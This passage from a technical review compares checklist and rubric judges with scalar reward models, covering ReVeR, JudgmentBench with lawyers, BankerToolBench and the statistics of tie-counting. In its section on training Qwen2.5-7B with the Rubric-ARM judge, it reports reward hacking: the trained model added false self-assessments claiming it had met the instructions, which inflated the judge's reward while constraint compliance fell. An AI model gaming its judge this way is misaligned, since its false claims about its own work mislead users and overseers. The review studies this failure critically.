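Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a 60% chance without a checklist, for a margin of 0.41. A checklist that raises this chance to 80% increases the margin to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers the chance to 30% gives a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. A checklist that lowers it only to 55% counts as neither, because the judge would still pick the preferred answer.

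The criteria writer learns to produce checklists like the most helpful one and unlike the most misleading one. The judge learns to label each checklist as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. If it labels a checklist misleading, it judges the answers again without that checklist.

The training set had 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback. C2 based on Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without checklists. On RewardBench, C2 stayed about 2 points ahead when the other judge got the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that checklists can improve on training with preference labels alone. Leaving out the misleading examples had the largest effect, lowering the average on three benchmarks from 83.5% to 80.7%.

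Kawabata and Sugawara didn't test a scalar reward model. C2 scores 87.8% on RM-Bench, 5 points below Skywork-V2, which is the same size but was trained on 26 million pairs. That comparison is weak evidence of which method would do better with equal data.

### Fitting criteria and weights together

Support Vector Rubrics, which Sun and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is even closer to a scalar reward model. It keeps a bank of about 1,000 criteria, drawn from the differences between preferred and rejected answers. For each prompt, a small neural network estimates which criteria are relevant, and the judge applies the top six.

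The judge compares the answers on one criterion at a time. The comparison score is 1 if only answer A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if both get the same mark. The method then adds 0.25 if the judge thinks A is better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if it thinks B is. A learned weight sets how much each criterion counts:

total = sum of (relevance × weight × comparison score)

If A is the preferred answer, the main part of the loss is log(1 + exp(−total)). This equals −log sigmoid(total), the loss that scalar reward models use, so the two methods have nearly the same training objective. However, a scalar reward model can use any feature of the text to separate the answers, while this method can use only the judge's verdicts on the chosen criteria.

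The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers in which the hardest examples determine the boundary between classes. After each round of fitting, Sun and colleagues collected the answer pairs that the method ranked wrongly or only narrowly ranked correctly. They had a language model write plausible but worse answers to the prompts for those pairs, then added criteria that separated these new answers from the preferred ones.

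The method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 61.0% for the scalar model Skywork-V2 and 83.1% for human-written checklists. When the six chosen criteria counted equally, the score fell to 64.3%, so most of the method's lead over Skywork-V2 depended on weights learned from preference labels.

The learned criteria and the human lists gave different results on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right on about half of those. For example, when a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, the learned criteria favored an answer with well-organized suggestions, but the human list required a revised text, which the annotator preferred.

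This method may have had an advantage on RubricBench because it was trained on 36,591 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed overlapping examples, but the remaining training pairs may still resemble the test pairs in their prompts and annotator preferences.

On the general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, almost the same as its judge without a checklist and about 3 points below Skywork-V2. It beat Skywork-V2 by 18 points on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2 but trailed it by 24 points on safety.

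### ReVeR's hard rules, principles and programs

Most of these methods write criteria by comparing answers, so they can miss a requirement that both answers meet or both fail. ReVeR, released in October 2026, instead uses a model with 4 billion parameters to write the criteria from the instruction alone (Liu and Wang, 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*). That model first identifies what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how an answer could fail while still looking relevant. Another model of the same size then judges each answer separately.

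The judge marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. The total is

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

Suppose a prompt has three hard rules and two principles. One answer meets all three rules but gets 20 on each principle, so it scores 3 + 40/202, or 3.198. Another meets two rules and gets 100 on both principles, so it scores 2 + 200/202, or 2.990. The first answer wins. Dividing by 101 per principle, instead of 100, keeps the second part below 1, so perfect marks on the principles can't make up for a broken rule.

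This is a strong assumption about preferences. Someone who asks for 200 words may well prefer an excellent answer of 205 words to a dull one of 200, but ReVeR would pick the dull one if the length were a hard rule.

ReVeR's judge can also run up to three short Python programs per answer, which helps with requirements that language models check badly. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for a college recommendation that contained the letter p at least 15 times. Neither answer named a college. ReVeR's program counted 16 p's in one answer and 13 in the other, and the answers scored 3.10 and 2.00 respectively. Rubric-ARM, a similar judge that compares answers side by side and can't run code, had the same rule, but in all six runs it chose the answer with 13 p's.

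ReVeR also judged answers to the question about saving 120,000 for 30 years, which didn't state an interest rate. Its criteria accepted either a request for the rate or a clearly stated assumption, but also required correct arithmetic. The answer that assumed 3% gave a total of $336,960.71 instead of the correct $291,271.50. ReVeR chose the answer with the request for the rate, as the annotator had, but partly because of this arithmetic error, which wasn't covered by the human checklist.

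### How often the teacher agreed with preference labels

Liu and Wang trained both models on examples from a much larger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The teacher wrote criteria for each prompt, then scored each answer without seeing the other. It never saw the preference label. Liu and Wang kept an example only if the preferred answer got the higher score.

This filter also serves as a large test of how well a strong checklist judge predicts preference labels. The teacher's rankings matched 30,310 of 41,388 labels, or 73.2%. It ranked the answers the other way in about 20% of cases, gave a tie in 5% and produced an invalid result in 2%.

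Liu and Wang refer to these as human labels, but many are not. Of the five sources, only HelpSteer3 consists entirely of human preferences.

| Source | Agreement | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 83.1% | A language model's ratings |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 77.2% | Programs that checked the constraints |
| Skywork-Reward | 75.0% | Mixed, including human ratings from HelpSteer2 |
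| Magpie | 71.2% | Synthetic data |
| HelpSteer3 | 67.9% | People |

The teacher agreed most with another language model's ratings and least with people's choices. The 15-point gap can't be attributed entirely to who chose the labels, because the sources also differ in difficulty. For example, *OpenRubrics* pairs the highest-rated UltraFeedback answer with the lowest-rated one, which makes those pairs easier to rank.

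The teacher's 67.9% agreement with human choices may be better than it looks, because ties count as misses and the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But neither a scalar reward model nor a judge without a checklist scored the same pairs, so the filter results don't show whether the checklist helped.

### ReVeR's accuracy by benchmark

The table gives the percentage of cases each method got right. "First version" is ReVeR after learning from the teacher, and "accuracy-trained" is ReVeR after further training of its criteria writer. The Skywork-V2 figures come from tests by Sun and colleagues, who reported six of the same categories.

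| Test | ReVeR, first version | ReVeR, accuracy-trained | Rubric-ARM, 8B | Skywork-V2, 8B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 81.0 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 99.4 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 74.3 | 79.6 | 90.4 |
| IFEval pairs | 81.4 | 83.3 | 70.8 | – |
| IFBench pairs | 73.8 | 75.9 | 65.9 | – |
| RM-Bench, chat | 65.9 | 65.4 | 69.2 | – |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 51.5 | 55.0 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
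| RewardBench 2, Focus | 75.3 | 69.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| RubricBench, chat | 52.7 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 63.0 |
| RubricBench, instruction following | 61.0 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 69.4 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 59.3 | 64.4 | 60.9 | – |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 71.6 | 72.9 | 62.4 | – |
| **Average of all 11** | **68.1** | **69.1** | **66.3** | – |

ReVeR clearly beat Rubric-ARM on instruction following, despite being half the size. Rubric-ARM did better on ordinary chat and much better on Focus. Scoring every answer five times and averaging the scores raised the accuracy-trained version's average to 73.8%.

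Liu and Wang didn't include scalar reward models in their comparison. Skywork-V2 scored higher than both versions of ReVeR in all six shared categories, including the two that test instruction following. Skywork-V2 has twice as many parameters as either ReVeR model and far more training data, so these scores aren't a fair test of the two methods. But they don't support the idea that ReVeR's criteria make it a better predictor than a good scalar model.

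The principles were much less useful than the hard rules. In about 41% of pairs across the benchmarks, both answers met the same number of hard rules, so the prediction depended on the principles. They predicted the preferred answer correctly only 58% to 59% of the time.

### More accurate criteria that match experts' less

The accuracy-trained version used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from the rewards they receive. The criteria writer received a reward of 1 if its criteria led the judge to score the preferred answer higher than the other, and 0 if they led to a tie or a lower score. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2.

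This raised average accuracy by 1 point but made the criteria less similar to the ones experts wrote for RubricBench. The table shows the changes, in percent, on two parts of that benchmark.

| Measure | Chat, before | Chat, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria recovered | 31.1 | 27.4 | 47.2 | 39.2 |
| Generated criteria that match an expert's | 37.5 | 29.3 | 48.3 | 39.0 |
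| Hard rules as a share of all criteria | 48.2 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Preference accuracy | 52.7 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 |

The checklist writer learned to use more principles because ties earn no reward. Two answers often meet the same hard rules, but marks from 0 to 100 on principles almost always break the tie. However, on the instruction-following prompts before this training, accuracy was only 43.4% when principles decided the result, compared with 75.8% when hard rules did. Using more principles therefore led to more wrong verdicts, which largely cancelled out the benefit of fewer ties.

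Some of the lost criteria were clear requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or using a limerick's five-line form. The new criteria were more general. For the chat prompts, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%.

The effect of this loss on prediction depends on the prompt. On instruction-following prompts, the accuracy-trained version ranked 37.0% of pairs correctly when its list covered none of the expert criteria and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria the list covered. Matching the experts' list seems to help when an answer can clearly fail the instruction, but not when the choice is more a matter of taste.

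### An accurate judge that trained a worse model

Liu and Wang also used the judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to each prompt. MulDimIF, like IFEval, tests whether answers satisfy constraints.

| Judge used in training | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
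| Rubric-RM | 80.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 73.8 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, first version | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, accuracy-trained | 80.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

Rubric-ARM was the most accurate of the pairwise rubric judges, but the model trained with it ended 3.2 points below its starting score on IFEval and 12.4 points below on MulDimIF. The share of IFEval prompts with every constraint met, under the benchmark's strictest measure, fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Rubric-RM was less accurate on the preference benchmarks, but training with it improved the IFEval score.

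After training with Rubric-ARM, the model ended 133 of its 541 IFEval answers with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training. Of these 133 answers, 56 claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training. The added text often broke the rules it claimed to follow, and the model failed 63% of the capitalization constraints in MulDimIF, up from 4%. A judge that only reads an answer may accept such a claim, but ReVeR counts the words, so claiming to meet a word limit doesn't change the result.

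The same model gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, or 2.5 after correction for style. The researchers didn't ask people whether they also preferred its answers.

The damage also depended on the training method. When Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM with DPO instead, the IFEval score rose to 80.3. DPO used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, which rarely contained self-praise. With GRPO, the judge kept scoring new answers as the model changed, so training could reinforce claims of success, which raised the reward.

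## Lawyers comparing answers and lawyers marking them against rubrics

In most of the experiments so far, a language model marked the answers against the criteria, so a low score could come from bad criteria or from bad marking. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers instead scored some answers against expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. Their comparisons recovered the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time.

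This test compared two ways of collecting human judgments and did not involve a trained reward model. It is still relevant because scalar reward models learn from comparisons like the lawyers', while checklist judges depend on criteria fixed in advance. If experts can't tell good answers from mediocre ones using a rubric, neither can a model that applies the rubric exactly as they do.

### Thirty legal tasks at three intended levels

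The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen concern transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor, and 14 concern litigation, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Each task has a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, with an average of 13. Answers earn points for including what they should and can lose points for errors.

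Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Each prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set them all to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Yang and colleagues generated 50 answers for each task at each level so that a few unusual answers would not skew the results.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, then either scored all three against the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

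| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.127 (0.067 to 0.186) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes | |

The win rate more closely resembles preference accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level won, with tied rubric scores counting as half a win. But the level named in the prompt, rather than a preference, determines which answer should win.

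The rank correlation pools the judgments of many lawyers. For each task, Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores at each level, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind scalar reward models, to the comparisons. They then compared each method's ranking of the three levels with the intended one. For three items, Spearman's rank correlation is

correlation = 1 − (sum of d²) / 4

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and its measured rank. The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5 and the reverse order gives −1. Random orders average 0, so the rubric scores did only slightly better than chance.

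Pooling explains why the gap is much wider on this measure than in the win rates. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of choosing the intended answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when individual judgments are no more likely to be right than wrong. The averaged rubric scores put two levels in the correct order in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the levels, which is not clearly better than guessing.

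A scalar reward model also benefits from learning the common tendency in many noisy choices. After training, however, it must score answers that nobody has compared, whereas the Bradley-Terry model here only summarized choices the lawyers had already made. Individual choices were hard to predict. When two lawyers compared answers from the same two levels of the same task, they favored the same level only 55.3% of the time, partly because they usually saw different answers.

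### Eight automated graders

Yang and colleagues also had eight language models judge the answers, and all eight had a higher win rate with comparisons than with the rubric. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for five of the models and the lawyers.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0 | 53.3 |
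| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0 | 46.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8's 89% does not show that it judges legal work better than lawyers do. In 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one, so a program that always picked the answer with more words would have scored higher than every judge in the table. The two Claude judges were also reading text by another Claude model, and may have recognized how that model writes when told to be excellent.

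GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance mainly because of the deductions. It gave "excellent" answers more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 and 9.4 on average), but also deducted more (3.0 and 1.9). A longer answer presumably contains more statements that a grader can count as errors. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Across all three pairs of levels, the rubric then put 71% of pairs in the right order, the same as GPT-5.4's comparisons.

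The same change did little for the lawyers. Without deductions, their scores ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" in 63% of tasks, up from 57%.

### Criteria that both answers met or both missed

To see why the lawyers' rubric scores separated the levels so poorly, Yang and colleagues separately examined each criterion that awards points. They compared every scored answer at one level with every scored answer to the same task at another level.

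| Levels compared | Higher level got more points | Equal | Higher level got fewer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

About three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even when one answer came from the top level and the other from the bottom, a criterion that separated them favored the better one only 57% of the time. The lawyers' total scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics were not simply too easy.

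In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, most often completeness. This emphasis on completeness may be the rubrics' main weakness. For example, a shallow memo and a subtle one can both earn a point for mentioning a filing deadline. The generated checklists in RubricBench may have failed for a similar reason, but experts wrote the criteria in these rubrics.

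Inconsistent marking made the problem worse. When several lawyers scored the same answer, their agreement was only moderate (0.442). The analysis of single criteria also mixes scores from strict and lenient lawyers, which hides some real differences between answers.

### Quality that experts recognize but can't list

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the comparisons' advantage. People may find it easier to choose between two things than to score one on its own. Legal quality may also be partly *tacit*, meaning that experienced lawyers can recognize persuasive force or good strategic judgment but struggle to set it out as criteria beforehand. A rubric would then direct their attention away from much of what matters.

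Comparing answers and marking them against rubrics both have a long history in educational measurement. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item has a position on a hidden scale, which people perceive with some random error. The further apart two items are, the more often people agree on which is higher, so researchers can estimate the items' positions from many comparisons. Thurstone's model assumes normally distributed errors, but gives similar results to the Bradley-Terry model.

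Alastair Pollitt brought the method to the assessment of students' work, as Bramley and Wheadon describe in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. Examiners compare two pieces of work and decide which is better overall, without a mark scheme. In the adaptive version, a computer uses the results so far to choose the next pair. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way, and the resulting order had a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. High reliability means that repeating the exercise should produce nearly the same order, but it doesn't show that the order reflects knowledge of geography.

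Mathematics educators use comparisons to assess outcomes that *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* calls "important but nebulous", such as conceptual understanding. The method has also spread beyond education. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) gathered 101 datasets from a range of disciplines.

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher question whether the advantage of comparative judgment comes from giving examiners a simpler task. Comparative judgment also applies a statistical model to many judgments, whereas a student's ordinary mark usually comes from one examiner. In JudgmentBench, the statistics can't be the whole explanation, because the rubric scores were also averages over about 17 judgments, and the comparisons still led on win rate, which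 involves no pooling within a pair.

The results by experience fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Yang and colleagues note that the advantage of comparisons over rubrics was more consistent among highly experienced lawyers, and cautiously suggest that comparisons may draw out what senior lawyers know. But the comparisons matched the intended order less often as experience increased, with a win rate of 74% for lawyers with four to seven years of practice, 68% for those with eight to eleven, and 56% for those with twenty or more. If comparisons worked by drawing on expertise, we would expect the win rate to rise with experience. However, the groups are small, and senior lawyers may have had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt, or been less impressed by length.

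### How much of the preference was for length

The median "excellent" answer was about twice as long as the "intermediate" answer to the same task. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the "excellent" answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 1,000 words and the old weaker answer had 600, the new weaker answer had about 1,400.

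The win rate of the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part due to length (L) and a remainder (Q), on the assumption that reversing the lengths only changes the sign of L:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. With equal lengths, the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of the time, so length accounts for roughly two thirds of its original lead over chance. The remaining 7.0 points are uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2. Comparisons would then be only slightly ahead of the 54% that rubric scores achieved, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the lawyers did not rescore the longer answers with the rubric.

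Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful analysis, and the new weak answers may have improved when the model had more room. But the size of the length gap made little difference in the original data. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers seem to have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was.

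The speed of the comparisons supports the same conclusion. In half of the pairs, the answers differed in length by more than about 595 words, which is more than most people read in 1.92 minutes, the typical time for a comparison. Each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything afresh, but many of them probably still skimmed.

A preference for longer memos makes lawyers' choices a less reliable guide to which memo is better, but a scalar reward model that had learned this preference would predict those choices more accurately. A rubric about filing deadlines and indemnities would not account for length.

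### Artificial quality levels and untested rubrics

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) accepts that comparisons are the strongest challenge to rubrics when the goal is to rank answers, but objects that nobody had validated JudgmentBench's rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also objects that JudgmentBench created its levels by prompting, which moved all six qualities together. When one answer is better in every way, a quick overall impression is enough. But one real memo may be thorough but badly reasoned, while another is sharp but misses an issue. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences.

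Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection with answers that mixed strong and weak qualities. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of these answers and had a win rate of 58% with comparisons and 45% with rubrics. This 13-point gap was about the same as its gap on neighboring levels in the original data. However, no lawyers took part, and GPT-5.4's rubric scores already had the problem with deductions.

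By contrast, a rubric clearly helped when a model graded student exams. Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four US law-school finals. With the professor's rubric, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's grades, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without it. GPT-5 did no better when it compared scripts in pairs, still using the rubric. If the professors used the same rubrics to set their grades, the rubric had an advantage, much as it does when annotators answer criteria before choosing. But the scripts were real answers of naturally varying quality.

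A rubric can also beat direct comparison at predicting expert preferences. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) tested two judges, both using GPT-5.5, on 136 pairs of written feedback on student essays. One judge compared the two pieces directly and matched the experts' consensus on 107 pairs (78.7%). The other marked each piece separately against yes/no criteria specific to the assignment and the essay, and matched the consensus on 125 (91.9%). This is one of the clearest cases of a checklist improving predictions of human preference, because both judges used the same model.

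Two features of that test probably helped the rubric. The pairs were matched for length, which removed the easiest cue to use in a comparison. The criteria were also based on the content of the particular essay, so graders could use them to check whether the feedback addressed real problems in it. Most of the legal criteria, by contrast, seem to have covered what any complete answer should include.

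### Bankers' choices and the checks they missed

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, April 2026) compared rubric scores with the preferences of investment bankers. Its 100 tasks are the kind junior bankers do, such as building a financial model in Excel or preparing slides for a client. The tasks took bankers five hours on average.

Its rubrics are much more detailed than the legal ones, with an average of 150 yes/no criteria per task and weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. An experienced banker completed each task, compared the result with an AI system's attempt and then wrote criteria to distinguish good work from bad. At least three other bankers reviewed the task and its rubric. The lists grew so long because different bankers had noticed different flaws in the same files during early trials. An AI agent that can open files and run code marks the work. Its verdicts matched bankers' marks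 on 88.2% of criteria, while bankers matched each other on 84.6%.

In the preference study, bankers saw two AI systems' work on the same task, without knowing which system produced each. They chose which was better on formatting, on accuracy and overall. The table gives the percentage of choices, excluding ties, that agreed with the rubric scores.

| Systems compared | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
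|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 51.7 | 82.6 | 75.9 |

GPT-5.4 averaged about 58 out of 100 on the benchmark and Grok 4 about 31, so almost any sensible method would have picked the same winner. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 53, is more informative, but it includes few choices. The percentages correspond to 15 of 29 choices on formatting, 19 of 23 on accuracy and 22 of 29 overall, so the true rate of overall agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%. Lau and colleagues don't make clear whether they used the scores on each task or each system's average. If they used averages, the figures only measure how often bankers preferred GPT-5.4.

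Agreement was higher on accuracy than on formatting by design, because senior bankers wanted technical correctness to count most. A fairer test of the formatting choices would compare them with the rubric's separate score for presentation. The study didn't include a holistic judge or scalar reward model, so we can't tell whether either would have predicted more than 75.9% of the bankers' choices.

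In a separate set of 172 ratings, twenty-one bankers judged how close a piece of work was to something they would send to their boss. They were 3.35 times as likely to rate work acceptable if it scored at least 80 on the rubric as if it scored lower. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept work if the first had found it acceptable. This suggests that the rubric predicted a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion did, although Lau and colleagues chose the cutoff of 80 because it worked best on these same ratings.

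After the preference study, the researchers asked the bankers about criteria they might have overlooked. Many admitted that they had missed critical checks, such as whether the key cells in a spreadsheet contained formulas or just typed-in numbers. Typed-in numbers are a serious fault in banking because nothing else in the spreadsheet updates when someone changes the purchase price. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to model the software company Datadog's purchase of its competitor PagerDuty under three financing plans. It did the calculations in a separate program and pasted in the results, and its work scored 22 out of 100 on the rubric.

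The fault is easy to miss in a side-by-side comparison because the numbers on the screen can look good. Claude Opus 4.6 often made this mistake in spreadsheets that otherwise looked promising, so the fault may explain some of the disagreements between bankers and the rubric. The evidence for this is informal. Lau and colleagues don't report how many bankers had missed something or whether any would have changed their choice. Asking people what they forgot also encourages them to find something.

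Still, the bankers' admissions show a limit of learning from experts' choices. If bankers regularly overlook typed-in numbers, training a scalar reward model on their preferences won't teach it to penalize those numbers, however many comparisons are used. Pooling choices cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most people make. A rubric avoids this mistake if even one of its writers thinks to include the check, but it may then predict the bankers' first choice less accurately because it penalizes a flaw they missed.

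## How test design changes which method wins

Preference accuracy depends on a test's labels and scoring rules as well as on the method. Several gaps between methods in the earlier experiments are so small that a different rule for ties, or a different set of a few hundred pairs, could have changed which method won.

### How disagreement between people limits accuracy

Suppose each pair has one answer that people would prefer if they judged carefully, and each annotator picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the rate of agreement is

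a = p² + (1 − p)²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², so

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree with each other 65% of the time, each one matches the underlying preference 77% of the time. If they agree 75% of the time, each matches it 85% of the time. A method that always picked the underlying preference would match a single annotator's labels at the same rate, because each of the annotator's mistakes would count as an error for the method. Using the majority vote of several annotators as the label raises this limit.

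| Agreement between two annotators | Highest score against one annotator | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| 73% (InstructGPT's contractors) | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% | 98% |

These limits are higher than the rates at which annotators agree, which people sometimes mistake for ceilings. Lambert and colleagues say older preference datasets have ceilings of 60% to 70% because annotators disagree, but several reward models in their tests averaged about 75% on a collection of such datasets. A model can score that high even if annotators agree only 65% of the time.

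The formula fails if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement is again 75%, but no method can beat 75%, because half the labels are random. In general, if annotators are drawn at random from the same group, the true limit lies between the agreement rate and the formula's value, which here are 75% and 85%.

Annotators may also differ in skill. If a careful annotator is right 95% of the time and a careless one 78%, they agree on about 75% of pairs, but a perfect predictor would agree with the careful one on 95%.

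Shared mistakes make the formula overestimate how often bankers are right, because two bankers who both overlook typed-in numbers still agree with each other.

Independent noise in the votes also shrinks the gap between methods, multiplying it by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a vote matches the underlying preference. If one method matches that preference 10 points more often than another, its measured lead is 7.1 points when two annotators agree 75% of the time and 5.5 points when they agree 65% of the time. A small lead on human votes can therefore reflect a larger real difference than the same lead on questions with right answers.

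However, this kind of noise should reverse a ranking only by chance, so a reversal probably means that the labels measure different things. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists scores for reward models trained on different public datasets. The model trained on Infinity-Preference beat the one trained on Tulu 2.5's data by 11.4 points on RewardBench (88.1% to 76.7%) but trailed it by 3.8 points on the human votes in PPE (62.8% to 66.6%).

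### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose a checklist ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 10 wrongly and ties on the other 20. Its accuracy is 70% if ties count as errors, 80% if each tie counts as half correct, and 87.5% (70 out of 80) if the researchers drop ties. A scalar reward model that never ties and ranks 78 pairs correctly would beat the checklist under the first rule and lose under the other two.

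| Rule | Tests that used it |
|---|---|
| A tie is an error | RewardBench; the HealthBench test by Deng and colleagues; the filter for ReVeR's training data |
| A tie is half a correct answer | Pairwise votes in the tests by Furuhashi and colleagues; rubric scores in JudgmentBench |
| Ties are dropped | Bankers' choices in BankerToolBench |
| Ties and near-ties are dropped | Tkachenko and colleagues on RubricBench |
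| The judge must pick an answer | *RubricBench* |

Counting ties as errors penalizes checklists more than scalar reward models, which almost never give two answers identical scores. When a reward model has no real basis for a choice, it still picks one answer and is right about half the time. Flipping a coin for every tie would raise the expected score of the checklist in the example from 70% to 80%. Giving half credit for ties has the same effect without the randomness, so it is the fairest choice if a paper reports only one number.

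Dropping the checklist's ties is reasonable if a person will judge those pairs instead, but it can make the comparison with the reward model unfair. Tied pairs are often the difficult ones, and the reward model still has to judge them. Both methods should be scored on the 80 pairs that the checklist didn't tie.

Tkachenko and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because smaller gaps might come from inconsistent marking. They applied this rule to each checklist generator separately, so the generators could have been tested on different sets of pairs. If one generator's checklists leave more of the hard pairs nearly tied, those pairs are dropped, and the generator can look more accurate for that reason alone. Reporting the share of pairs kept makes each generator's accuracy much easier to interpret.

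The rule for counting ties matters less when marks are fine-grained. Exact ties were probably rare in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, where each mark was an average of 25 scores. With yes/no marks, Zhou and Tan's direct checklists scored 75%, 82.5% or 88.2%, depending on how ties were counted.

### When a gap could be due to chance

With n pairs and an accuracy of q, the 95% margin of error is about

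1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

For RubricBench's 1,147 pairs, the margin is 2.9 points at 50% accuracy and 2.1 points at 85%. The table gives the margin at 50% accuracy for other sizes from earlier tests.

| Test | Pairs | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Tan's RewardBench sample | 100 | ±9.8 |
| The RubricBench pairs used by Deng and colleagues | 230 | ±6.5 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | ±5.2 |
| Chat Hard in RewardBench | 456 | ±4.6 |
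| RubricBench | 1,147 | ±2.9 |
| PPE votes used by Shen and colleagues | 10,200 | ±1.0 |

The checklist of Viswanathan and colleagues won only on Chat Hard, where it judged 368 of the 456 pairs correctly (80.7%) and ArmoRM judged 350 correctly (76.8%). If the two methods had judged separate samples, the 95% interval for the 3.9-point difference would run from −1.4 to 9.3 points, and two equally accurate methods would differ by at least 3.9 points about 14% of the time.

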